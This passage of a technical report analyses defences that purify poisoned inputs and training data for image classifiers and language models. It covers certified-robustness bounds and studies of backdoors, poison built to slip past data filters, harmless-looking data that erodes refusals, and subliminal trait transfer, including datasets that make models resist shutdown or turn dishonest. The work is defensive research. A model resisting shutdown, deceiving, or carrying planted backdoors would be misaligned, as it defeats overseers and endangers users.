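Examples can also affect the output directly, by supplying words and facts. An, Zhang and Dredze found a case where a model turned a document about police using GPS trackers into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. The proof excludes this effect by assuming that, within each mode, the prediction doesn't depend on the examples. If the examples lowered *g* or *h*, the output could become less safe even though the benign mode had become more probable. The direct effect could also help, since a rewriter might borrow a harmless question from an example.

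It is also unclear whether language models follow Bayes' rule at all. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this by giving models sequences of random outcomes, such as coin flips, where the order carries no information. A Bayesian model's average prediction should stay the same if it first generates some of the missing outcomes itself, because it learns nothing new from its own guesses. Most of the models roughly passed this test on short runs of coin flips, but they failed on longer runs and on other kinds of data. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old, and the tasks were artificial.

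Bayes' rule can still be a good approximation. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed models up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a certain personality, such as a narcissistic one, and measured how often the models' own answers then fitted it. They used a formula with two hidden concepts, much like Halloran and Bhatt's two modes. Leaving out a term for direct changes to the model's internal activations, the formula is

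log odds = *k* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

where *N* is the number of examples and *k*, *γ* and *α* are constants fitted to the data. Its predictions for data not used in the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' average behaviour. This supports the use of odds, but every example in these tests showed the target behaviour directly. The fitted *γ* describes the effect of such examples and says nothing about the effect of harmless questions on a rewriter.

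The exponent is below 1, so each further example adds less evidence than the one before. If *α* were 0.5, going from 3 to 12 examples would double the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 3 would become 3² = 9. With independent examples, it would become 3⁴ = 81. A defender therefore can't assume that a weak effect from three examples will become strong with twelve.

### What the theorems leave out

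Neither theorem gives the size of the improvement. In the worked example, the second theorem holds with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, but the chance of a benign output rises by only about 1 percentage point.

In the experiments, a given sample might not improve even if every assumption held. The rewriter always picked the most probable token, so each prompt had only one possible output, and the probability of benign text was either 0 or 1. If both prompts produce benign text, both probabilities are 1 and the strict inequality is false. If the two modes strongly prefer different first words, the rewriter follows whichever mode has a probability above one half. Raising the benign mode's probability from 0.20 to 0.43 would then leave the first word unchanged. The likelihood ratio would have to exceed 4 to change it.

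The theorems also don't compare rewriting with leaving the sample unchanged. A harmless sample is already in the benign set, so rewriting can't make it more likely to be benign and might make it less so. The theorems don't require the output to keep the sample's meaning either.

Finally, the theorems do not cover the model trained on the rewritten data. If the worked example applied to each of 400 poisoned samples, the expected number of harmful outputs would fall from 292 to 214. Those 214 might still be enough to plant the behaviour, depending on the attack and the training, neither of which appears in the proof.

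### What the experiments support without the proof

Open-book rewriting did better than closed-book rewriting for all four models in both sets of tests, and the retrieved examples very probably caused the difference. This conclusion doesn't require hidden modes or Bayes' rule.

The experiments don't show which property of the examples mattered. It could have been their harmless content, their similarity to the sample or the format they demonstrated. Halloran and Bhatt could have separated these explanations by also testing random benign examples and neutral text of the same length. They say the results on poison without a trigger validate the second theorem, but they measured how the trained models behaved, not how many of the rewritten texts were benign.

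They also say the theorems guarantee that open-book rewriting beats paraphrasing and dynamic prompt rewriting. The proof doesn't cover those comparisons, because it assumes that both prompts contain the same instruction *s*, and these two methods use different instructions. The evidence that open-book rewriting beats them is entirely experimental.

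## When does projection lower the probability of a harmful output?

Two bounds on how often the rewritten text is harmful follow from standard facts of probability. The theorems for open-book rewriting don't bound this frequency. We derived both bounds for this report, and they are not published theorems about purification.

Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that a system produces a harmful output on input *x*. If an attacker submits *x*, the system receives *T*(*x*), so the defender wants the average of *h*(*T*(*x*)) over the purifier's random draws to be small.

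### Matching the benign distribution

Let *Q* be the distribution of purified inputs and *p* the benign distribution. The total variation distance TV(*Q*, *p*) is the largest difference between the probabilities that *Q* and *p* give to the same set of inputs. If 8% of purified prompts mention passwords but only 3% of benign ones do, the distance is at least 0.05. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distribution bound is

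average harm under *Q* ≤ average harm under *p* + TV(*Q*, *p*)

The difference between the two averages is ∫ *h*(*x*)(*Q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)) d*x*. Only inputs that are more probable under *Q* than under *p* can contribute positively to this integral. Since *h* is never above 1, the integral is at most the total excess probability of those inputs, which equals the total variation distance.

If benign inputs lead to harm 1% of the time and the distance is 0.05, purified inputs lead to harm at most 6% of the time. The actual rate can come close to this bound. For example, if 95% of purified inputs are ordinary benign ones and the other 5% are of a kind that never occurs in benign data and always causes harm, the rate is 5.95%.

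Here *h* depends only on what the system receives. If a purifier turns a picture of a cat into a perfect picture of a dog, the answer "dog" is correct for the purified picture, even though the original showed a cat. To count this as an error, the defender would have to compare distributions of pairs of a purified image and the original's true label.

### Why processing alone guarantees no gain

Let *q* be the distribution of attacked inputs, and write *T*(*q*) and *T*(*p*) for the distributions after purification. According to the data-processing inequality,

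TV(*T*(*q*), *T*(*p*)) ≤ TV(*q*, *p*)

Any test that distinguishes purified attacks from purified benign inputs also works on the original inputs, because the tester can apply *T* first. Applying *T* therefore can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. It also can't increase the KL divergence between them.

The inequality allows the distance to stay the same, as it does when *T* changes nothing or makes a change that someone could reverse. Even a large drop may not help. A purifier that replaced every input with the same harmful prompt would reduce the distance to zero, because purified attacks and purified benign inputs would be identical. The distribution bound requires a comparison with real benign inputs, which adds a term:

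TV(*T*(*q*), *p*) ≤ TV(*T*(*q*), *T*(*p*)) + TV(*T*(*p*), *p*)

The first term on the right measures what remains of the attack, and the second measures how much the purifier distorts benign data. If they are 0.03 and 0.04, and benign inputs cause harm 1% of the time, the bound is 8%.

Any strict decrease in the first term must come from a property of the particular purifier. Nie and colleagues' theorem on DiffPure showed that Gaussian noise has such a property. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (Wu, Ye and Gu, 2022) states a similar result for the complete process: the divergence between the outputs for a clean image and its attacked version strictly decreases as the purifier adds more noise or repeats the procedure, though the decrease may be tiny.

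The second term grows with the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, added noise to 3,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and removed it in one step with a diffusion model. If *a* is the share of signal variance that remains, the result differs from the original by

√((1 − *a*)/*a*) × (actual noise − estimated noise)

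The factor in front is 1 at *a* = 0.5 and 3 at *a* = 0.1, so the same error in estimating the noise has three times the effect at *a* = 0.1. The measured distances between originals and denoised images rose steadily with the noise. These are distances between individual images, so they don't give the total variation distance.

In practice, nobody can calculate the distance between the distributions of purified and benign inputs for photographs or free text. A defender could estimate a lower limit by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of input apart. If it were right 60% of the time on an equal mix of the two, the distance would be at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. But a guarantee needs an upper limit, and a classifier that fails to find a difference doesn't provide one.

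### A purifier that always matches must forget its input

The attacker chooses the input, so a guarantee has to hold for every *x*, not just on average. Suppose that the distribution of *T*(*x*) is within δ of *p* for every possible *x*, and that a classifier has to sort purified images into ten equally common classes. Let *A*ᵢ be the set of purified images that it puts in class *i*. An image of class *i* lands in *A*ᵢ with probability at most *p*(*A*ᵢ) + δ. The ten sets don't overlap, so the values *p*(*A*ᵢ) add up to at most 1 and average at most 1/10. The classifier's accuracy is therefore at most

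1/10 + δ

With δ = 0.05 this is 15%, compared with 10% for guessing. No classifier can do better than 15%, because the purifier has removed almost all information about the original image.

A purifier can keep information if it only has to match *p* on average over all inputs, but then the bound does little to limit how often attacks succeed. If 1% of inputs are attacks and the purifier leaves every input unchanged, the overall distance from *p* is at most 0.01, but every attack may still succeed.

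The defender could instead require a purified question about kettles to look like a random benign question about kettles. The bound then holds with the distribution of benign kettle questions in place of *p*, and purification preserves the topic. By the same argument, though, the purifier must discard nearly everything else in the question.

### Landing in a benign set

A purifier can keep much more if it aims at a benign set *B*. Suppose that harm is at most α for every input in *B*, and that *T*(*x*) lands in *B* with probability at least 1 − β for every *x*. When it lands there, the probability of harm is at most α, and when it misses, the probability is at most 1. This gives the set bound:

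average of *h*(*T*(*x*)) ≤ α + β

With α = 1% and β = 2%, the probability of harm is at most 3% for any input the attacker chooses. The argument doesn't require projection to make different inputs look alike. For example, HTML escaping always produces text in its benign set, so β = 0, but a program can still recover the original comment exactly.

α has to cover the worst input in *B*, because an attacker may be able to steer the purifier towards it, whereas the distribution bound uses only average harm on benign inputs. The set of images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce contains adversarial examples, so α is 1 for that set. A defender could choose a smaller set, but would have to show that it contains no adversarial examples.

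For free text, nobody has established useful values of α and β. With a deterministic rewriter, such as Halloran and Bhatt's, β is 1 if even one possible text defeats it.

The set bound guarantees an improvement only for inputs that would have caused harm more than α + β of the time. In the example above, a request that succeeds 40% of the time without a purifier would succeed at most 3% of the time with one, but a request that causes harm 0.1% of the time without a purifier could cause harm more often with one. Even at 3% per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 26%.

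### Guarantees for small perturbations

Both bounds hold even if the attacker can submit any input. Guarantees for images are easier to obtain if the attacker can move a clean image only a limited distance. The most widely used method is randomised smoothing, which makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A the probability of the most common label and *p*_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the most common label stays the same if the attacker moves the image by a straight-line distance of less than

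*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(*u*) is the value below which a standard Gaussian draw falls with probability *u*. For σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

*R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Moving the image by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*. In the worst case, the probability of the right label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d*/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, it falls from 0.90 to 0.78 at *d* = 0.25, to 0.61 at *d* = 0.5 and to 0.50 at *d* = 0.64, where the runner-up draws level.

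An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so *p*_A is low and the radius is small or zero. Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier can raise *p*_A. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form one classifier. By the data-processing inequality, no step after the noise is added can make the clean and attacked images easier to tell apart. A poor denoiser shrinks the radius, but the guarantee holds even if the denoised images don't closely match the benign distribution.

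### Smoothing with a diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and an existing classifier, without training either for the purpose. They find the time in the forward process at which the model expects the same amount of noise, which is where

(1 − *a*)/*a* = σ²

For σ = 0.5 on the model's pixel scale, *a* is 0.8. The method scales the noisy image by √*a*, uses the model to estimate the clean image in a single step, and classifies the estimate.

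Classifiers were more accurate on these one-step estimates than on images from the full reverse process. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the model already has all the available information about the original when it makes its first estimate. Each further step adds noise, which can only destroy some of that information.

To certify an image, the program repeats this thousands of times because it has to estimate *p*_A from samples. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the program can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that *p*_A is at least 99.93%. At σ = 0.25, this limits the radius to 0.80. *LipNeXt* (2026) criticises smoothing for requiring this much computation and for the small chance of certifying an image that an attacker can alter successfully.

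Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, run the reverse process in several steps, repeat it 40 times for each noisy image and take a majority vote. Their theory explains when this should recover the right label. Starting from an attacked image *x*ₐ, an exact reverse process produces a clean image *x* with a probability density proportional to

*p*(*x*) · exp(−‖*x* − *x*ₐ‖² / (2σ²))

The result is therefore likely to be both common in the data and close to the attacked image. Suppose that the only candidates are a cat and a dog at distance 4 from each other, and that the purifier picks the one with the higher density. The attacker has to move the cat this far towards the dog to change the answer:

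| Noise | Both equally common | Cat 7.4 times as common | Dog 7.4 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| σ = 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

More noise makes the purifier rely more on how common each image is. This protects common images, but the purifier may change an unusual image into something else even without an attack. The theorem that gives these distances assumes an exact reverse process and a purifier that always picks the densest point, whereas the real system draws samples and takes a vote among them. The guarantees that Xiao and colleagues report come from randomised smoothing instead.

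*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) denoises each noisy image once, then adds a little noise to 21 copies of the result and averages the predictions of a classifier trained on noisy images. The extra classifications take much less computation than repeated denoising. The paper also tightens Nie and colleagues' limit on how far a purified image can be from the clean original. This limit resembles the set bound, with a ball around the original as the set, but the ball is still so large that it will contain many images the classifier gets wrong.

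Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier to handle the denoiser's mistakes. For each training image, they searched for noise that made the denoised image especially hard for the classifier to classify, then trained it on the denoised image.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least the given radius.

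| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Each figure in a row uses the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single system achieves a whole row. With σ = 0.25, *DiffSmooth* labelled 83.8% of unmodified images correctly and certified 77.2% at radius 0.5, but none at radius 1.0. With σ = 1, it certified 24.8% at radius 3.0 but labelled only 50.8% of unmodified images correctly. The test sets and classifiers also differ between rows. Hedayatnia and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images, so differences of a few points from the other methods may be due to chance.

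*DensePure*'s advantage also depends on how much computation the defender has available. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, reran the earlier methods with a smaller classifier. *DensePure* with five votes took 52 minutes to certify one image, while Carlini and colleagues' method took less than four. *DensePure* certified more images at radius 0.5 (64.6% compared with 61.0%) but fewer at radius 1.0 (38.4% compared with 41.4%). Lei and colleagues' own model, which classifies noisy images without a separate denoiser, took six seconds and certified 62.6% at radius 0.5 and 45.2% at radius 1.0. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation, making certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing.

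These radii are small. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale produces an attack of length 0.5. The tests of DiffPure on ImageNet allowed each value to shift by up to 4 steps, for a length of up to about 6. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is therefore no evidence about those attacks. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) acknowledges that smoothing still certifies only small attacks and makes classifiers less accurate on legitimate images.

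### Sufficient conditions under the manifold assumption

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, derive a guarantee without random noise. An encoder compresses an image into a short code, a decoder turns the code back into an image, and a classifier labels the code. The theorem has three conditions:

- An ideal classifier with human-level vision gives the clean image *x* the right label, and gives the same label to every image within distance τ of it.
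- The classifier of codes always gives the label that the ideal classifier would give to the decoded image.
- Encoding and decoding *x* changes it by a distance κ that is no greater than τ.

A purifier then exists that protects *x* against every attack of size up to

(τ − κ)/2

The proof resembles Tramèr's argument about filters. The purifier searches within (τ − κ)/2 of the attacked image for any image that changes by at most κ when encoded and decoded. The clean image qualifies, so at least one exists. The image it finds is at most τ − κ from *x*, and decoding moves it by at most another κ. The decoded image is therefore within τ of *x*, so the ideal classifier labels it correctly, and by the second condition the classifier of codes does too.

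For handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that people still recognise a digit when every pixel changes by up to 85 out of 255. If encoding and decoding changed each pixel by at most 25, the guarantee would cover attacks that change each pixel by up to 30.

The second condition is the main difficulty. If the code were the image itself, κ would be 0, but the classifier of codes would have to be the ideal classifier. A short code may make the task easier, but nobody has a human-level classifier to check the condition against. Yang and colleagues train an autoencoder and a classifier together and use gradient steps for the search, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their working system.

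### Poisoned samples that survive purification

For training data, the defender has to limit the combined effect of all the poisoned samples that survive purification. If an attacker plants 100 poisoned samples and each survives with probability 0.1, the expected number of survivors is 10. If they survive independently, the chance that more than 20 survive is less than 0.1%. But if the attacker plants 100 copies of one text and the rewriter is deterministic, either all of them survive or none do. If that text has a 10% chance of surviving, the expected number of survivors is still 10, but the chance that more than 20 survive is now 10%.

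The distribution bound extends to whole datasets. If the purifier treats each sample independently and every purified sample is within δ of *p*, then *n* purified samples together are within *n*δ of *n* benign ones. With δ = 0.001, purifying 100 samples adds at most 0.1 to the probability that the trained model is harmful. With 1,000 samples the bound reaches 1, so it guarantees nothing. *n* includes every purified sample, because the purifier also changes the clean ones.

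The set bound does not extend in this way. It limits the harm from one purified input, but a model can learn something harmful from many samples that are each in the benign set.

### Does the number or the share of poisoned samples matter?

Whether ten poisoned documents that survive projection are dangerous may depend on how much clean data surrounds them. In pretraining, however, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than their share of the data. Their backdoor needed more than 100 poisoned documents at every model size, so ten would have been too few.

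The experiments covered 72 models. For the two smaller sizes, Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the clean data, which made little difference to the backdoor. They then continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using a trigger that switched its output from English to German. Across poison shares from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data.

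The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the unrelated, harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had minimal effect on the attack success rate. However, the dataset always contained exactly as many refusals of harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned samples, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the defender added many more refusals.

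These results concern simple backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, though further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. For poison without a trigger, the share of poisoned data probably matters more, because the model also learns from clean data to behave differently on the same kinds of input.

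### Poison confined to a feasible set

An older theorem does limit the damage to a trained model, and it depends on the share. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, published in 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang studied defenders who discard every training point outside a feasible set *F*, such as points too far from the centre of their class. The attacker may add any points inside *F*. Let ε be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. For any choice of model parameters θ, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is at most

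average clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point in *F*)

Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data is at most that total. The total is no higher than θ's total loss on the same data, to which each poisoned point adds at most θ's largest loss on *F*. Dividing by the number of clean points gives the bound. With enough data, average loss on the clean training points is close to average loss on new clean points.

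Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.10 on clean data and a maximum loss of 2 on *F*. With 3% poison, the bound is 0.10 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16. If *F* were large enough for the maximum loss to be 100, the bound would be 3.10. A purifier that moved every training point into *F* would give the same kind of guarantee, but for the loss on purified clean data.

The argument assumes that training finds the best possible parameters, which is realistic for simple linear classifiers but not for neural networks. It also assumes that discarding unusual clean points does little harm, and that *F* is fixed. If the defender calculates the class centres from poisoned data, the attacker can move *F*. Even with a suitable *F*, the damage can be large. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang found that two image datasets were resilient to poisoning, but adding 3% poisoned data could raise the error rate on IMDB film reviews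 from 12% to 23%.

The role of ε here is compatible with Souly and colleagues' results because the bound applies to average loss on clean inputs, which almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. So a model can have a very low average loss and still do what the attacker wants whenever the trigger appears.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed poisoned data to pass several common filters, including ones that flag points far from their neighbours or with unusually high training loss. They placed the poisoned points close together so that each had near neighbours, and searched for the most damaging points that would still evade the filters. With 3% poisoned data, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Earlier attacks that ignored the filters failed against them. Projection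 onto *F* would not stop an attack built entirely from points inside *F*, because a true projection does not move those points.

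## Can a dataset do harm when every sample reads as benign?

If every sample in a dataset is already in the benign set, a true projection returns the same dataset, and the trained model will be as harmful as without the defence. A purifier that only makes each sample look benign therefore helps before training only if the harm comes from the content of individual samples. Real rewriters also change harmless samples, so they might break up a harmful pattern by accident, but keeping every output in the benign set doesn't guarantee this.

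### Harmless data can weaken safety training

Dolly is a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, fine-tuned three models on it for a single pass and then gave them harmful requests. StrongREJECT's scoring model rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was. The average was 0.300 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.204 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.224 for Qwen2.5 32B. Without this fine-tuning, the same models scored 0.026, 0.088 and 0.095 in a separate test on requests from the same collection. Harmless data more than doubled both Qwen models' scores and raised Llama's more than tenfold.

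In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama 3 8B still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its activations for both had shifted towards compliance. Almost every request in an instruction dataset gets an answer, so a model trained on one could plausibly learn to answer more readily in general.

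To find out which samples contribute most, they took 100 harmful requests, each with one response that complies and one that refuses. Subtracting the average activations of the refusals from those of the compliant responses gave a compliance direction *v*. The score of a training sample is then

(*h*(*y*′) − *h*(*y*)) · *v*

where *h* is the average activation over a response, *y*′ is the response in the dataset and *y* is the one the model would have given before fine-tuning. Generating *y* for every sample would take too long, so the program estimates *h*(*y*) from the activation at the end of the prompt. A high score means that the sample pulls the model towards compliance.

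One study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different selections of 1,000 Dolly samples and measured how many harmful requests the model then answered. One comparison used Llama Guard, a model that judges whether a text is unsafe.

| Dolly samples used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.75% |
| Random | 37.0% |
| Highest DataShield scores | 91.0% |
| Lowest DataShield scores | 2.0% |
| Most unsafe according to Llama Guard | 82.5% |
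| Least unsafe according to Llama Guard | 66.75% |

The samples that Llama Guard rated safest did more damage than random ones. How harmless a sample reads is therefore a poor guide to its effect in training, and a purifier that relies on how samples read would have no basis for changing the damaging ones. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions were more likely to weaken safety, and that the responses involved tended to be longer.

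The damage also builds up over many samples. With 1,000 random Dolly samples, the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 11.0% to 21.5%. With 10,000, it reached 80.5%. Removing the 2,000 highest-scoring samples lowered it to 47.0%, the best result of the five filters compared but still more than four times the original rate.

Open-book rewriting would probably not remove this effect, because a reworded question with a helpful answer is still an example of compliance. The method's 256-token limit might help a little if long answers are part of the cause.

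### Narrow data can change general behaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) point out that this data was harmless but esoteric, and they test the kind of data a business might use.

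Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on most other topics too, including criminal justice and the environment. The answers were in dry academic prose, were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation check. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved the model to the left. On 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, fine-tuning on the right-leaning answers raised the average extremity score from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model fine-tuned on 100 conversations about music, with answers that favoured country music, scored 0.65. Some of the prompts were leading questions, so these scores don't show how often ordinary users would see such views. The models' accuracy on mathematics problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the original, so an ordinary test of ability would have missed the change.

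Any one of the economics answers could have come from a real economist, so it belongs in any reasonable benign set, but the dataset as a whole is very improbable. If ordinary answers were equally likely to lean left or right, the probability that 200 independent answers would all lean right would be 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶⁰. A purifier that only made each answer read as benign would leave the slant in place. Replacing each answer with a random benign answer to the same question would remove the slant, but it would also remove whatever the developer wanted the model to learn from the originals.

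In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and responses that read like ordinary training data. Each dataset made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. To be included, a dataset only had to raise the behaviour clearly above the model's usual rate, so many of the effects may be small. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills had made a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest. Anthropic left that part of the training out of the next version.

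Reading the data is a weak safeguard when people do it, but language models do it better. On 64 of the datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a behaviour in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing, and a frontier language model did so in 86%. Both judged a dataset from many examples together, whereas a rewriter sees one sample at a time.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a way to estimate the side effects of fine-tuning from a model's internals before training it. For one hidden preference in Qwen2.5 32B, the method predicted a rate of 23.2%, but the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. The prediction was still closer than the 0% predicted by checks of the data's keywords and meaning. On another model, the method took 449 seconds of processor time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

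### Subliminal learning

The economics answers had a visible slant, but in subliminal learning a model acquires a trait from another model's data even though the data do not express that trait. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers fine-tuned to behave badly in general also passed that behaviour on through numbers.

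Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small enough training step on a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, build on this theorem, and the simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose that the student has weights *θ* and the teacher has weights *θ* + Δ, where Δ is small. For a given input, let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the step size. The part of this change that points along Δ is proportional to

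Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever their outputs differ. This holds whether the input is a list of numbers or a question about kettles.

The argument requires both models to start from the same weights. Otherwise their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and *J*Δ no longer describes the difference. The argument also assumes the trait is in the teacher's weights, so it doesn't directly cover most of the experiments, in which the teacher gets its preference from a prompt.

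### A rewriter can pass on its own traits

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass through paraphrases, which are much closer to what a rewriting defence produces. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. They discarded any paraphrase that a second model scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, and any with words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal.

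Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without that preference. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, and the 3.6-point gain for owls could have been due to chance. The gains were similar when the teachers paraphrased sentences that attacked the animal, such as claims that dolphins are vicious bullies, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Fewer than 0.5% of these paraphrases had detectably softened the criticism. The experiment covered only one model and only harmless preferences.

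A rewriter is such a source, because it writes every sample in the purified dataset. If it has an unwanted trait and the conditions for transfer hold, the defence would spread that trait to previously clean samples. Halloran and Bhatt used a rewriter whose developers had removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model trained on its output might also become less likely to refuse, even if no rewritten sample contained anything harmful.

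Nobody appears to have tested whether a rewriting defence passes the rewriter's traits to models trained on its output. One test would be to rewrite a clean dataset twice, once with a rewriter that refuses harmful requests and once with a version that doesn't, and compare the models trained on the results. Halloran and Bhatt used a single rewriter, so their experiments can't distinguish traits it may have passed on from poison it failed to remove.

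The risk is smaller if the rewriter and the trained model have different base models, because subliminal learning occurs most reliably between copies of the same model. Choosing a rewriter from another family is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee safety. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports hidden effects in real preference data (records of which of two answers people or models preferred) that carried over to different student models.

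Rewriting by another model might also remove traits that the original data carried, because it replaces the wording that transmits them, but the evidence is mixed. Gisler and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts weakened the transfer. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, also paraphrased the prompts, but in many of their tests the student still acquired the trait. Neither result shows what happens when a model rewrites the responses, which are what the student learns to produce. The effect of the poison in *Phantom Transfer* survived all eleven data-level defences tested, including paraphrasing by another model.

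### The steering-vector explanation

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why the base model matters. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's activations, pushes its behaviour in a certain direction. They calculated the teacher's vector by comparing its activations *h* with and without the instruction to love an animal:

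*v* = average over *x* of [*h*(instruction and *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction and *x*)]

Here *x* is a prompt about something else, such as a request to continue a list of numbers. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its own activations shifted in nearly the same direction.

Two interventions support the claim that this vector causes the transfer. When Blank and colleagues removed it from the teacher's activations but left the instruction in place, the resulting data passed on almost none of the preference. When they undid the shift along the student's own vector after training, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. The rest may depend on changes that a single vector doesn't capture.

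The owl vector makes the model talk about owls when the subject is animals, and it also makes small, arbitrary changes to the numbers the model writes. These changes depend on how that particular model represents things internally. A student with the same internals can reproduce them most easily by learning the vector, and it then acquires the preference for owls too. Learning its own owl vector wouldn't help a different model predict the numbers. In one test, steering the model OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting number sequences from Qwen.

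This account also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, how strongly a vector could steer Qwen towards an animal correlated with how strongly the student acquired the preference (r = 0.75). For four animals, the vector had no effect on the model's choices, and students didn't acquire those preferences.

Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. When they trained all the weights, the student learned the vector less consistently and did not acquire the trait. The transfer also failed with plain gradient descent and required an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. Low-rank training and such optimisers are both common in fine-tuning, which means many developers can't rely on full training or plain gradient descent to prevent the transfer.

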